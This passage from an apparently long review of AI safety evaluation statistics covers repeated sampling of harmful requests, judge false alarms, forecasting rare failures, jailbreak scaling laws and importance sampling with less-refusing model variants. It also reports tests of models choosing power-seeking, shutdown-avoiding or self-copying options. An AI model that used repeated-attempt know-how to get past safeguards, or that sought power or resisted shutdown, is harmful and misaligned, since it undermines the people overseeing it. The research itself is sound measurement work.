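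These figures average over temperatures, but most tests use only one. With the five greedy answers as the reference, one answer gave the right label for 98.7% of prompts. At a temperature of 1.0, one answer was right for 90.3% and three for 94.8%. Larsen recommends at least three attempts per prompt in the conclusion and gives more specific advice in the abstract: one attempt with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. The agreement figures are slightly inflated because Larsen drew the small samples from the same answers that defined the true label, so a sample of all 20 would always agree with it.

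Larsen's true label describes what the model usually does with a prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues looked for any failure at all. Three attempts can therefore be enough for Larsen even though 10,000 are not enough for Angell and colleagues. If a prompt has p = 1%, most of the three answers will be refusals 99.97% of the time, so three attempts identify the usual behaviour almost perfectly, but they have only about a 3% chance of including a failure. In the supermarket analogy, Larsen's method would classify the station branch as one that checks ages, even though it sells to one under-age visitor in four.

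The usual label for a prompt is hard to determine when the model's answers are split. If the probability of failure, p, is 40%, the majority of three answers gives the wrong label about 35% of the time. Repeated attempts on the same prompt would easily show that a failure is possible, which is hard to show when p is tiny.

The undecided prompts in Larsen's experiment were mostly requests for copyrighted text. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. These counts are approximate because Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. Much of the disagreement between single attempts and the true label therefore probably involves requests whose harmfulness is debatable. The 7.5% is not the share of dangerous requests that a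 single attempt wrongly passes as safe.

In Larsen's data, the any-of-k rate for k = 20 is 13%: 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced full compliance at least once. Larsen estimates that someone repeating one of these 454 requests would need a median of two attempts to get a compliant answer. That median covers only prompts that fail often enough to be caught in 20 attempts. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of full compliance per attempt has a 2% chance of appearing in this group, and most of the requests on which Llama-3.1-8B eventually failed for Angell and colleagues would probably be missing from it.

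### Average failure rates

Researchers can also use repeated attempts to estimate the average failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrowed the idea of accelerated stress testing from electronics, where engineers expose weak components quickly through stresses such as heat, high voltage and vibration. The experiment used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, and gpt-4o-mini labelled the answers.

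Broadwater's main comparison is between the 100-answer test and a shallow test of the same models, with three answers per prompt at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfectly safe, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978 in the shallow test. In the 100-answer test, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%, respectively. Broadwater concludes that the shallow test concealed a large difference in reliability.

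The number of answers per prompt cannot explain this gap. If the prompts, temperature and scoring are the same, three answers per prompt and 100 answers per prompt have the same expected average, and the larger number only reduces the noise. The published scoring rule gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for an answer that neither refuses nor gives outright harmful help, and 0 for anything worse. Applying that rule to Broadwater's label counts from the 100-answer test gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma, well below the three-answer scores of 0.989 and 0.978. Chance in a sample of 270 answers would not normally produce differences that large, so the two tests probably scored the answers differently. The number of answers per prompt does affect the share of prompts with no failures, which Broadwater found was lower for every model in the 100-answer test.

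The definition of failure had a large effect too. Broadwater counted incoherent answers as failures, and these accounted for 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS-20B's 7.8% failure rate. The judge's instructions also required an explicit refusal of any harmful request, so a model that changed the subject failed. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B by this broad definition, 4.2 times as often if only harmful answers count, and 11.4 times as often if harmful answers and missing refusals count but incoherent answers do not. Gemma is worse by all three definitions, but how much worse depends on which definition matters to the buyer.

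Broadwater reports that the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and that 50 answers to each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95 per model, against $0.06 for three answers. Repeating prompts is therefore cheap, but it cannot make up for having few of them. If the 90 prompts are a sample from a wider population, Gemma's 19.5% failure rate could be off by as much as eight percentage points in either direction, however many times the model answers each one. In an earlier stage of the same work, for example, Gemma failed only 5.5% of the time on a different set of prompts, answered at temperature zero.

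A shorter report, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), describes the same method and gives the same figures for that earlier stage, so it does not count as independent confirmation. But it reports about 225 prompts in the main comparison instead of about 90.

Repeating a whole benchmark shows how much a published score depends on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran the 440 unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench five times on each of two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, at a temperature of 0.7. They did so before and after fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on ordinary questions and answers with the safety-related ones removed. Fine-tuning made the models comply with more unsafe requests and generally widened the spread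 of scores across the five runs. The spread probably widened because fine-tuning moved many prompts from a near-zero probability of compliance, where repeated attempts nearly always agree, to a probability in the middle of the range, where they often don't.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Sampling noise in the answers alone could spread five such results over up to about five points, and this gap was the widest of many. But the scores also differed between seeds at temperature zero, so some of the variation came from training. A developer who fine-tunes a model once and tests it once cannot tell how much of the score is due to chance.

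These experiments also help interpret the mixed comparison in Angell and colleagues' table, because they show how temperature affects the average failure rate. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased that rate for the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. In Broadwater's tests, Gemma's rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% at 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Larsen found full compliance least common at 1.0 and suspects that the answers had become less coherent. If temperature typically moves the average by a few points, and not always upward, it is unlikely to account for much of the rise from 1.6% to 74.0%. A nonzero temperature does make that rise possible, since 10,000 greedy answers to one request would be nearly identical.

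### How judge errors accumulate

All of these results depend on a judge, and repetition gives the judge more chances to be wrong. The clearest case is the 100-answer experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where the share of the 50 requests with a reported failure was 100% using a judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases, 80% using a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% using Qwen3-30B, a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at about 42%, by an informal standard. Some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

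The phrase-matching judge had found no failures when each request got one answer, so its errors were not obvious in a single-attempt test. Even uncommon errors could make most requests look like failures when each got many answers. If 5% of the answers to each request contained no refusal phrase, a test with one answer per request would flag two or three requests on average and sometimes none, but a test with 100 answers per request would flag practically every request.

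If false alarms are independent, the formula for any failure in k attempts also applies to them, with p replaced by f, the chance that the judge wrongly flags a safe answer. The table shows how many prompts would appear to fail if the model never failed.

| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
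| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 10% |

Even a judge that is right about 99.5% of safe answers would report failures on 39% of prompts for a perfectly safe model over 100 attempts per prompt. Over 10,000 attempts per prompt, one false alarm per 10,000 safe answers would be enough to produce a reported failure rate of 63%, about the rate Angell and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B.

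Missed failures do less damage to an any-of-k rate. Nguyen and colleagues write the rate at which a judge flags answers as

flagged rate = (share of failures caught) × p + f × (1 − p)

If a judge misses a fifth of real failures, the effect is the same as lowering p, the chance that an answer fails, by a fifth, and extra attempts can make up for that. False alarms add to the measured failure rate even when p is zero, and when p is very small they can outnumber the real failures the judge catches. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and the judge catches 80% of failures but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers. In a million answers, it would flag about 80 real failures and 100 safe answers.

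Angell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that language-model judges make mistakes, but they report no false-alarm rate for theirs. Their second way of estimating p, which gathers answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, mostly agrees with the 10,000-answer counts. Both methods rely on the same judge, however, so their agreement does not show that the judge is accurate.

If false alarms were independent and equally likely for every request, a rate of 1 in 50,000 would be enough to explain all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%, so that model's false-alarm rate cannot be much higher. At the same rate, false alarms could explain at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

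The assumption that the judge errs equally often on every model's answers is weak. Larsen found that one judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to two identical answers in 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. A different judge could well show a similar imbalance between Olmo and Llama, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 on Llama's refusals would be enough to produce most of Llama's 74%.

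Errors may also cluster on particular prompts, which would make them accumulate more slowly than the table suggests. In Larsen's data, one judge labelled 30,453 answers from two models as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 940 of those, about 3%, as full compliance. If that 3% were spread evenly, about 46% of prompts would have at least one such answer in 20. But Claude found full compliance for only 454 combinations of prompt and model, which is at most 26% of the prompts for these two models even if all 454 belonged to them, so the judges must have disagreed repeatedly about the same prompts. (Some of the 940 labels may also be correct, since nobody established which judge was right.) The table therefore gives the worst case for a given average error rate, for the same reason that the any-of-k rate is highest when every prompt has the same p.

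Checking the judge in advance is hardly practical with this many attempts. Under the rule of three, people would have to label about 300,000 safe answers to show that the judge wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000. Broadwater manually reviewed 100 judged answers, but even if all 100 had been safe and judged correctly, a false-alarm rate of 3% would still be plausible.

Checking the flagged answers afterwards is much easier. A request belongs in the any-of-k count if it has one real failure, so a person can read one flagged answer per request and read another for that request only if the first was a false alarm. For Olmo-3-7B that would mean reading 56 answers out of more than three million, and for Llama-3.1-8B a little over 230. If false alarms were common, the person would have to read more, but the check would then be well worth doing.

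A yes-or-no label hides how serious the failures are. Angell and colleagues print one answer from Llama-3.1-8B that scored 0.75. It offers general information, warns that the activity is illegal, and then describes the general steps involved. Fraser and colleagues found that the SORRY-Bench judge could mark two models as fulfilling the same hateful request when one wrote an essentially harmless text and the other a far more toxic one. When a test samples 10,000 answers per request, the first answer to reach the threshold decides the result, so a small change in the threshold could change the any-of-k rate a good deal.

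### Agents that must succeed every time

For agents, researchers often report pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in every one of k runs. It is an all-of-k rate that requires each run to complete the task, rather than to avoid a failure. An agent that completes each task with probability 90% has a pass^8 of 43%, because 0.9^8 is about 0.43. An agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. Both agents have the same average success rate, so researchers cannot distinguish them by running each task once.

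Like the any-of-k rate, pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) has an unbiased estimate. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), so seven successes in eight runs give an estimated 50% chance of four successes in a row.

Pass^k measures whether an agent completes a task in all k attempts, not whether it acts safely. An agent that stops to ask for help fails the task without breaking any rule, and one that exceeds its spending limit to finish the task may pass. To measure safety, a tester has to label each run separately for forbidden actions and use those labels to calculate how often all k runs avoid them. Making an agent more persistent, for example, could raise its pass^k rate and lower its safety rate.

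The resampling experiments described here do not measure this for agents. To limit computation, Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first, and Broadwater leaves agents with tools, memory and retries to future work. Longer runs are also more likely to include a failure. If each of 50 steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, about 5% of runs will include a breach.

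### Models and prompts in these experiments

Most of the models are open-weight and small, with 1 billion to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The main exception is GPT-4o, in Broadwater's comparison. Larger models could have much lower failure probabilities or fail on different prompts, and Larsen says the results may not carry over to them. Limited access is one obstacle to testing them. A researcher can run a small open model 10,000 times per prompt on a few graphics processors, but a company charges for every answer from its own model and may block an account that sends thousands of harmful requests. Larsen also ran the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company normally adds. The results are therefore for the bare models, while a commercial service may also put a separate filter between its model and the user.

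Nearly all the prompts come from collections of harmful requests. Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by a volume of use to estimate about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B. These estimates apply to queries like the 90 in the test. Most people don't send a chatbot such requests, so the figure for a real service would probably be far lower, but nobody can say how much lower without a sample of its traffic.

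Angell and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B harmless questions, 20 leading ones about opinions and 20 about doubtful facts, 10,000 times each. GPT-OSS-120B judged whether the answers flattered the user or made things up. Both models flattered the user much less often than they made things up. The researchers chose questions likely to cause these failures because a typical harmless question would produce too few to count, and they suggest simulating ordinary users as a next step.

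Repeating a prompt 10,000 times gives a precise estimate of p only for that exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change p by several orders of magnitude, so a request that never fails in 10,000 attempts may fail quickly when worded differently.

These experiments use only fresh attempts, so the p they measure applies to a person who repeatedly sends the identical request in new conversations, but not to a person who learns from each refusal or an agent that keeps notes.

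## Forecasts from small tests to large numbers of queries

A popular model handles far more queries than any test can include, even one that samples ten thousand answers per request. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict failures at large scale from a small sample. They check a method by making a forecast from a small part of a large dataset and comparing it with the rest.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a few hundred test queries to predict how likely the worst of many thousands of new queries is to produce a failure. Other researchers keep the same requests and predict how many will produce at least one failure if someone repeats each of them hundreds of times.

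### The worst query in a hundred thousand

A test without failures is still informative if the tester can measure p for each query. A model may refuse two queries every time in an ordinary test even though one has a p of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. The highest values of p in a test show how quickly the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. The method of Jones and colleagues extends that trend in four steps:

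1. Estimate p for every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its frequency, meaning the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a frequency of 1/n, read off the score there and convert it back into a probability.

The double logarithm in step 2 turns probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, into scores that can take any value, so any point on the extended line converts back into a valid probability.

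If S is the share of queries with a score of at least Q, the fitted line is log S = aQ + b, where a is negative because high scores are rare. The worst query in n corresponds to S = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b, which gives Q = −(log n + b)/a

The paper's next line has log n − b, but the equation before it gives log n + b, so the minus sign is presumably an error. Converting the score back gives −log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same proportion every time n grows tenfold.

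Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. Another drop of a third gives 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000, which means a p of about 0.2%. A further one gives 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, or about 1.7%. (With the sign as printed, the formula would put the worst query in 100 at about 99% instead of one in a million.)

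The forecast is sensitive to the last points measured on the line. Halving the p of the worst query in 1,000, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, would lower the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 from 1.7% to 0.6%.

Jones and colleagues justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. One of its theorems states that, for a wide range of populations, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three distributions. These include the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of S falls almost in a straight line at high scores. They give only an informal argument for expecting a Gumbel here, by analogy with how a model's prediction errors shrink during training, so the main evidence for the line is how well it forecasts.

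Even if the theory applies, the line may not stay straight for long. The maximum of many samples from a normal distribution also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal distribution's S bends steadily downwards. A straight line fitted near the end of such data would overestimate how bad the worst query is in a much larger set.

### Three measures of risk

The same line yields forecasts of three quantities.

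Worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries. In the example, it is 1.7% for 100,000 queries. This measure is useful when an attacker tries many queries, finds the most effective one and keeps using it.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the tester finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold and takes 1/n. In the example, the line reaches a p of 10% at about 2.6 million queries, so roughly one query in 2.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time.

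Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation, drawing n values of p at random from the measured values for ordinary queries and from the extended line for queries too rare to appear in the test. If the line in the example described all queries, 100,000 queries would have about a 12% chance of producing at least one failure, seven times the risk from the worst query alone. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high p.

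### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, a model without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers put the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They used the results of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

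Measuring p by sampling would have taken an enormous number of answers, so most of the tests used a substitute. Multiplying the probabilities a model assigns to each successive token in a sentence gives the chance that the model will write exactly that sentence. For each substance, the researchers chose one sentence containing harmful information and used its probability as p. In other tests, they used the probability of a key word within the sentence.

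The table converts the paper's average errors from powers of ten to factors. A factor of 50 means that a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low. The baseline is a log-normal forecast, which assumes that all the test queries' scores follow a bell curve and calculates the extremes from the curve's average and spread.

| Forecast | What p measured | Error of the extended line | Error of the log-normal forecast |
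|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | Fixed sentence | 50 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | Key word in that sentence | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | Fixed sentence | 20 | 330 |
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | Key word anywhere in sampled answers | 1.5 | Too few failures to fit |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | Choosing the misaligned option | 1.1 | 1.3 |
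| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | Choosing the misaligned option | 11 | 12,500 |

According to the paper's introduction, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within one order of magnitude of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. The figure was 72% for the worst-query forecasts in the main tests, and the rest were often far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000, assuming that the 72% and the average describe the same forecasts.

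Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The extended line underestimated the worst query in 34% of forecasts, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. In a separate test, Jones and colleagues found that their method tended to overestimate, and that the overestimates grew as it forecast further ahead. A downward bend in the true curve would produce this pattern.

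The fixed-sentence results test whether the extremes of a distribution follow a predictable trend. They do not measure the chance of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other sentences. Because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny, the worst-query forecasts could be wrong by a factor of 50 on average and still have absolute errors below two percentage points.

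Only one set of tests sampled answers about the dangerous substances. The researchers sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 per query where failures were very rare. They counted an answer as a failure if the key word appeared anywhere in it. They left out substances for which some query produced failures at least half the time in an initial test. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure rate among at most 10,000.

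These forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the larger set would contain nothing worse than the test. When the worst query's p rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. The main text gives the average absolute error as 17 percentage points, but the appendix gives it as 12. The error factor is much smaller than for fixed sentences partly because p was much larger. A forecast would have to be as low as 1.2% to underestimate a p of 60% by a factor of 50.

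Random noise may also have made this test look more successful than it was. If 1,000 queries all had a p of exactly 1% and each were answered 100 times, the highest observed failure rate would usually be 5% or 6%, and higher still among 10,000 queries. A line fitted to the top ten rates would therefore rise even though no query was worse than any other. The larger set would seem to confirm the forecast because its rates come from similarly small samples. Noise matters less when the worst queries have a high true failure rate.

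Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts that gave an assistant various jobs and personalities. The tested model, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered multiple-choice questions under these prompts. Each question offered one misaligned option and one acceptable one. Here the "query" is the system prompt, and p is the probability of choosing the misaligned option. Calculating p requires neither sampling nor a substitute for the behaviour.

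Across the individual questions, the worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The gap was smaller on questions where no test prompt had raised p above 50%, at 14 points versus 18. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the two methods were about equally accurate. They caution that a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect its behavior in open-ended work.

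In 223 settings, the researchers also used the method to predict whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the most dangerous query for the same total cost. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Power laws when the requests stay the same

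The forecasts so far concern new queries. For repeated requests, Schaeffer and colleagues compared their power-law theory with data from two earlier projects, one on maths problems and one on attacks against several companies' models. As the theory predicts, the curves for individual problems and requests were exponential, while the averages mostly followed a power law.

Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attacks on it succeeded on every request within the available attempts. Its any-of-k rate rose faster than it would under a power law because no group of very resistant requests slowed the increase.

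An attack can change the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found roughly a power law for Llama and OLMo models without an attack. For weaker models under a strong attack, they needed an extra exponential term:

all-of-k rate ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C sets the overall level, ν controls the power law and μ controls the exponential part. In their explanation, μ is above zero when the attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of failure. A GPT model still followed a power law under attack, but Llama-3.2-3B did not.

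A test with few attempts can easily miss the exponential part. With C = 1, ν = 0.3 and μ = 0.001, about 23% of requests are still clean after 100 attempts, compared with 25% under the power law alone. After 5,000 attempts the figures are 0.05% and 8%. A developer who fitted a power law to a test without attacks could therefore badly underestimate the risk from a determined attacker.

A common way to forecast is to plot the results on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several problems with this method. The points on the plot come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also not yet have reached its long-run slope. In the paper's tests, the extended line sometimes predicted success rates above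 100%.

For example, suppose the share of requests still clean after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at 1 attempt to 17% at 10, and a straight line through those points on log-log axes forecasts 0.5% at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is about 5%, because the second term falls slowly and is by then the larger one. This forecast overstates the risk, unlike the one in the example with the exponential term, which understated it.

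### Fitting a Beta distribution to a few attempts

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the Beta model to the observed failure counts. They compared forecasts with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem on programming, mathematics and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts were closer to the recorded results than either the straight line or the earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorted estimated rates into bins and tended to forecast too low. (Schaeffer and Kazdan are authors of both papers.)

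Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the budget is allocated, giving each new attempt to the request with the fewest failures so far, or to the least-tried of these if several are tied. This avoids a risk of Neyman allocation, which can stop testing a request because a first round found no failures. In simulations, the rule helped most when a few requests were much more resistant than the rest and made little difference when most were resistant. They say its effect is hard to isolate in their real data.

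Feng and colleagues fit the same Beta model but use the result differently. Their preferred forecast starts from the any-of-n rate observed in the test and uses only the fitted α to extend it:

any-of-k rate ≈ 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n/k)^α

Suppose 60% of requests fail at least once in 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. The other 40% never fail in those attempts. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies that 40% by 10^(−0.3), or about a half, so about 80% of requests are forecast to fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Starting from an observed rate limits the forecast error when the Beta distribution fits imperfectly.

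Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They combined three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which gave 12 combinations, and collected 10,000 attempts per request for each. From 100 of those attempts, they forecast the any-of-1,000 rate with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its table of results supports 1.66.)

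The baseline method had an average error of 12.04 points. It puts each request's observed failure rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it predicts that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail. The other method's error of less than two points is small enough to be useful, although such a weak baseline is easy to beat. With only ten attempts per request, it predicted one any-of-50 rate as 93.05% when the true figure was 93.3%.

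Nine of the 12 forecasts for 1,000 attempts were too low and two were too high. The largest error was an underestimate of six points. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, and the failures seemed to involve too many requests with p close to 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate and leave a correction to future work.

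The choice of judge made more difference than the forecasting error of 1.66 percentage points. For the same model and attack, the two judges' any-of-1,000 rates differed by about four points on average and by almost ten in one case. The forecasting error measures how well the method predicts a judge's future verdicts, including the judge's false alarms.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

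A forecast is most valuable when a single-attempt test would rank the options wrongly. Feng and colleagues found such a case when they compared two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini. One succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the other overtook it at 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%.

In their results, the ranking of two models also reverses with repeated attempts, which matters more to someone choosing a model to deploy. Under one attack and one judge, the fitted Beta distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 5% against Llama-3.1-8B and 15% against GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama looks about three times as safe. Over 1,000 attempts, however, 97.6% of requests succeeded against Llama and 92.6% against GPT-4.1-mini.

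The reversal is explained by the fitted values of α, which are 0.81 for Llama and 0.37 for GPT-4.1-mini. The lower α means that GPT-4.1-mini has a larger share of requests with an extremely low p. It fails more often on the easier requests but refuses the hardest ones for more attempts. With the other judge, the two models were almost level after 1,000 attempts, at 88.0% and 88.6%.

### How much testing a forecast needs

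If the tester assumes a Beta distribution, tests with far fewer than k attempts per request can help estimate the any-of-k rate, which changes the earlier argument about breadth and depth. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

The number of requests mattered less in their real data. Using 80 of the 159 requests raised the average forecasting error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9. These forecasts were still for requests from the same benchmark.

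In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested a more flexible version that fits a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to the data. They used 104 combinations of models and benchmarks in mathematics and science, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They forecast pass^60, the chance of 60 successes in a row, from ten attempts per task. The average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the method that uses each task's observed success rate directly.

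With five attempts per task, the average error for two measures of repeated success was 1.4 points on a benchmark of 3,600 science questions and 4.8 points on a set of 30 mathematics problems. The number of tasks probably explains part of the difference, although the models and the difficulty of the tasks also varied. A single Beta distribution was enough for every five-attempt fit to the science questions.

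Tironi and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, which matter as much as the central forecast for safety decisions. For 20 models on 30 mathematics problems, every 95% interval contained the result from the full data, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend forecasting only for more attempts than the test included, because direct counting is more accurate up to that number. Their data include no safety tests, so the errors may differ in size for rare failures.

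### What the forecasts assume

All these methods assume that future queries or requests resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same collection of generated queries. The data that Kazdan and Feng held back resembled the tested data even more closely, because it consisted mainly of further attempts on the same requests. None of these experiments checks a forecast against queries from real users. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. This would help if users' behaviour stayed the same, but conditions can change after a release.

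A forecast can also fail when the test queries come from the right population but are too few to include rare queries on which the model fails. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses an unusual language in which the model fails 5% of the time. A random test of 1,000 queries has about an 82% chance of containing no such query, and the trend among the other queries can't be used to predict failures in that language. Yet a million queries would include about 200 in that language, and the model would fail on about ten of them.

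Published checks have tested these forecasts only over limited ranges. For worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most from 100 queries to 90,000, and their largest sets had at most a few hundred thousand queries. They expect the line to extend to billions because billions are only a little farther along a logarithmic plot. But a bend too slight to see over three powers of ten can produce a large error over seven. Kazdan and colleagues made 10,000 attempts, so they could not check any p below about 1 in 10,000, and they note that large developers need forecasts for far more attempts.

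Finally, the forecasts assume that attackers do not adapt their attempts to earlier results. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who choose their queries in advance, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which one attempt uses the result of the previous one. The forecasts therefore do not cover a person who learns from each refusal.

Extending the line is also difficult in practice because it requires accurate values of p for the worst queries in the test. If the highest p is one in a million, we would have to sample millions of answers per query to see even a few failures. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which deliberately generates more of the rare answers and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

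## Estimating the probability of a very rare output

Suppose a model fails on a query with probability p = 1 in 10,000. A test with 500 ordinary samples has only about a 5% chance of including a failure, so it will usually estimate p as zero. If a failure does appear, the estimate will be at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high. Reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes about a hundred failures, and therefore about a million samples. For a p of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate that it would take about 100 billion samples.

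Importance sampling can give a usable estimate from far fewer answers, because the tester samples from a variant of the model that fails more often.

### How importance sampling works

Once the tester has a variant, the estimate takes three steps:

1. Sample n answers from the variant and have the judge label each one.
2. Give each failure a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer divided by the probability that the variant would. Safe answers count as zero.
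3. Add up the weights and divide by n, the total number of answers.

In symbols, let P(x) be the original model's probability of writing answer x and Q(x) the variant's, and let h(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

estimate of p = (1/n) × the sum of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over the n answers

Suppose 250 of 500 answers are failures, with an average weight of 2 × 10^-4. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 10^-4, or 1 in 10,000.

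This works because p is the sum of P(x) over every failing answer. Each answer appears among the variant's samples in proportion to Q(x), so weighting it by P(x)/Q(x) cancels Q(x) and leaves P(x). The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as the variant can write every failing answer that the original can.

The tester can calculate the weights because both models assign a probability to every token. For each token, the tester divides the original's probability by the variant's, and an answer's weight is the product of these ratios, so small differences compound. If the original gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability 8% lower than the variant does, the weight is about 2 × 10^-4. If the difference is 10%, the weight is about a ninth of that.

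If all the failures in the example had the same weight, the standard error would be about 4.5% of p. Ordinary sampling would need five million answers to match that. Real weights vary, sometimes enormously, and the error grows with the variation. The ideal variant would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would be enough, but building such a variant would require knowing p. Altering the model more strongly produces more failures but makes the weights more uneven, so a real variant has to balance the two.

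### Agreement with direct counts

Angell and colleagues made their variants without retraining, by changing a model's internal signals as it wrote so that it refused less often. They blended the variant's predictions with the original's so that the variant could still write anything the original could. They tried various settings on a tenth of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, then chose one combination for each model and used it for all 313 requests.

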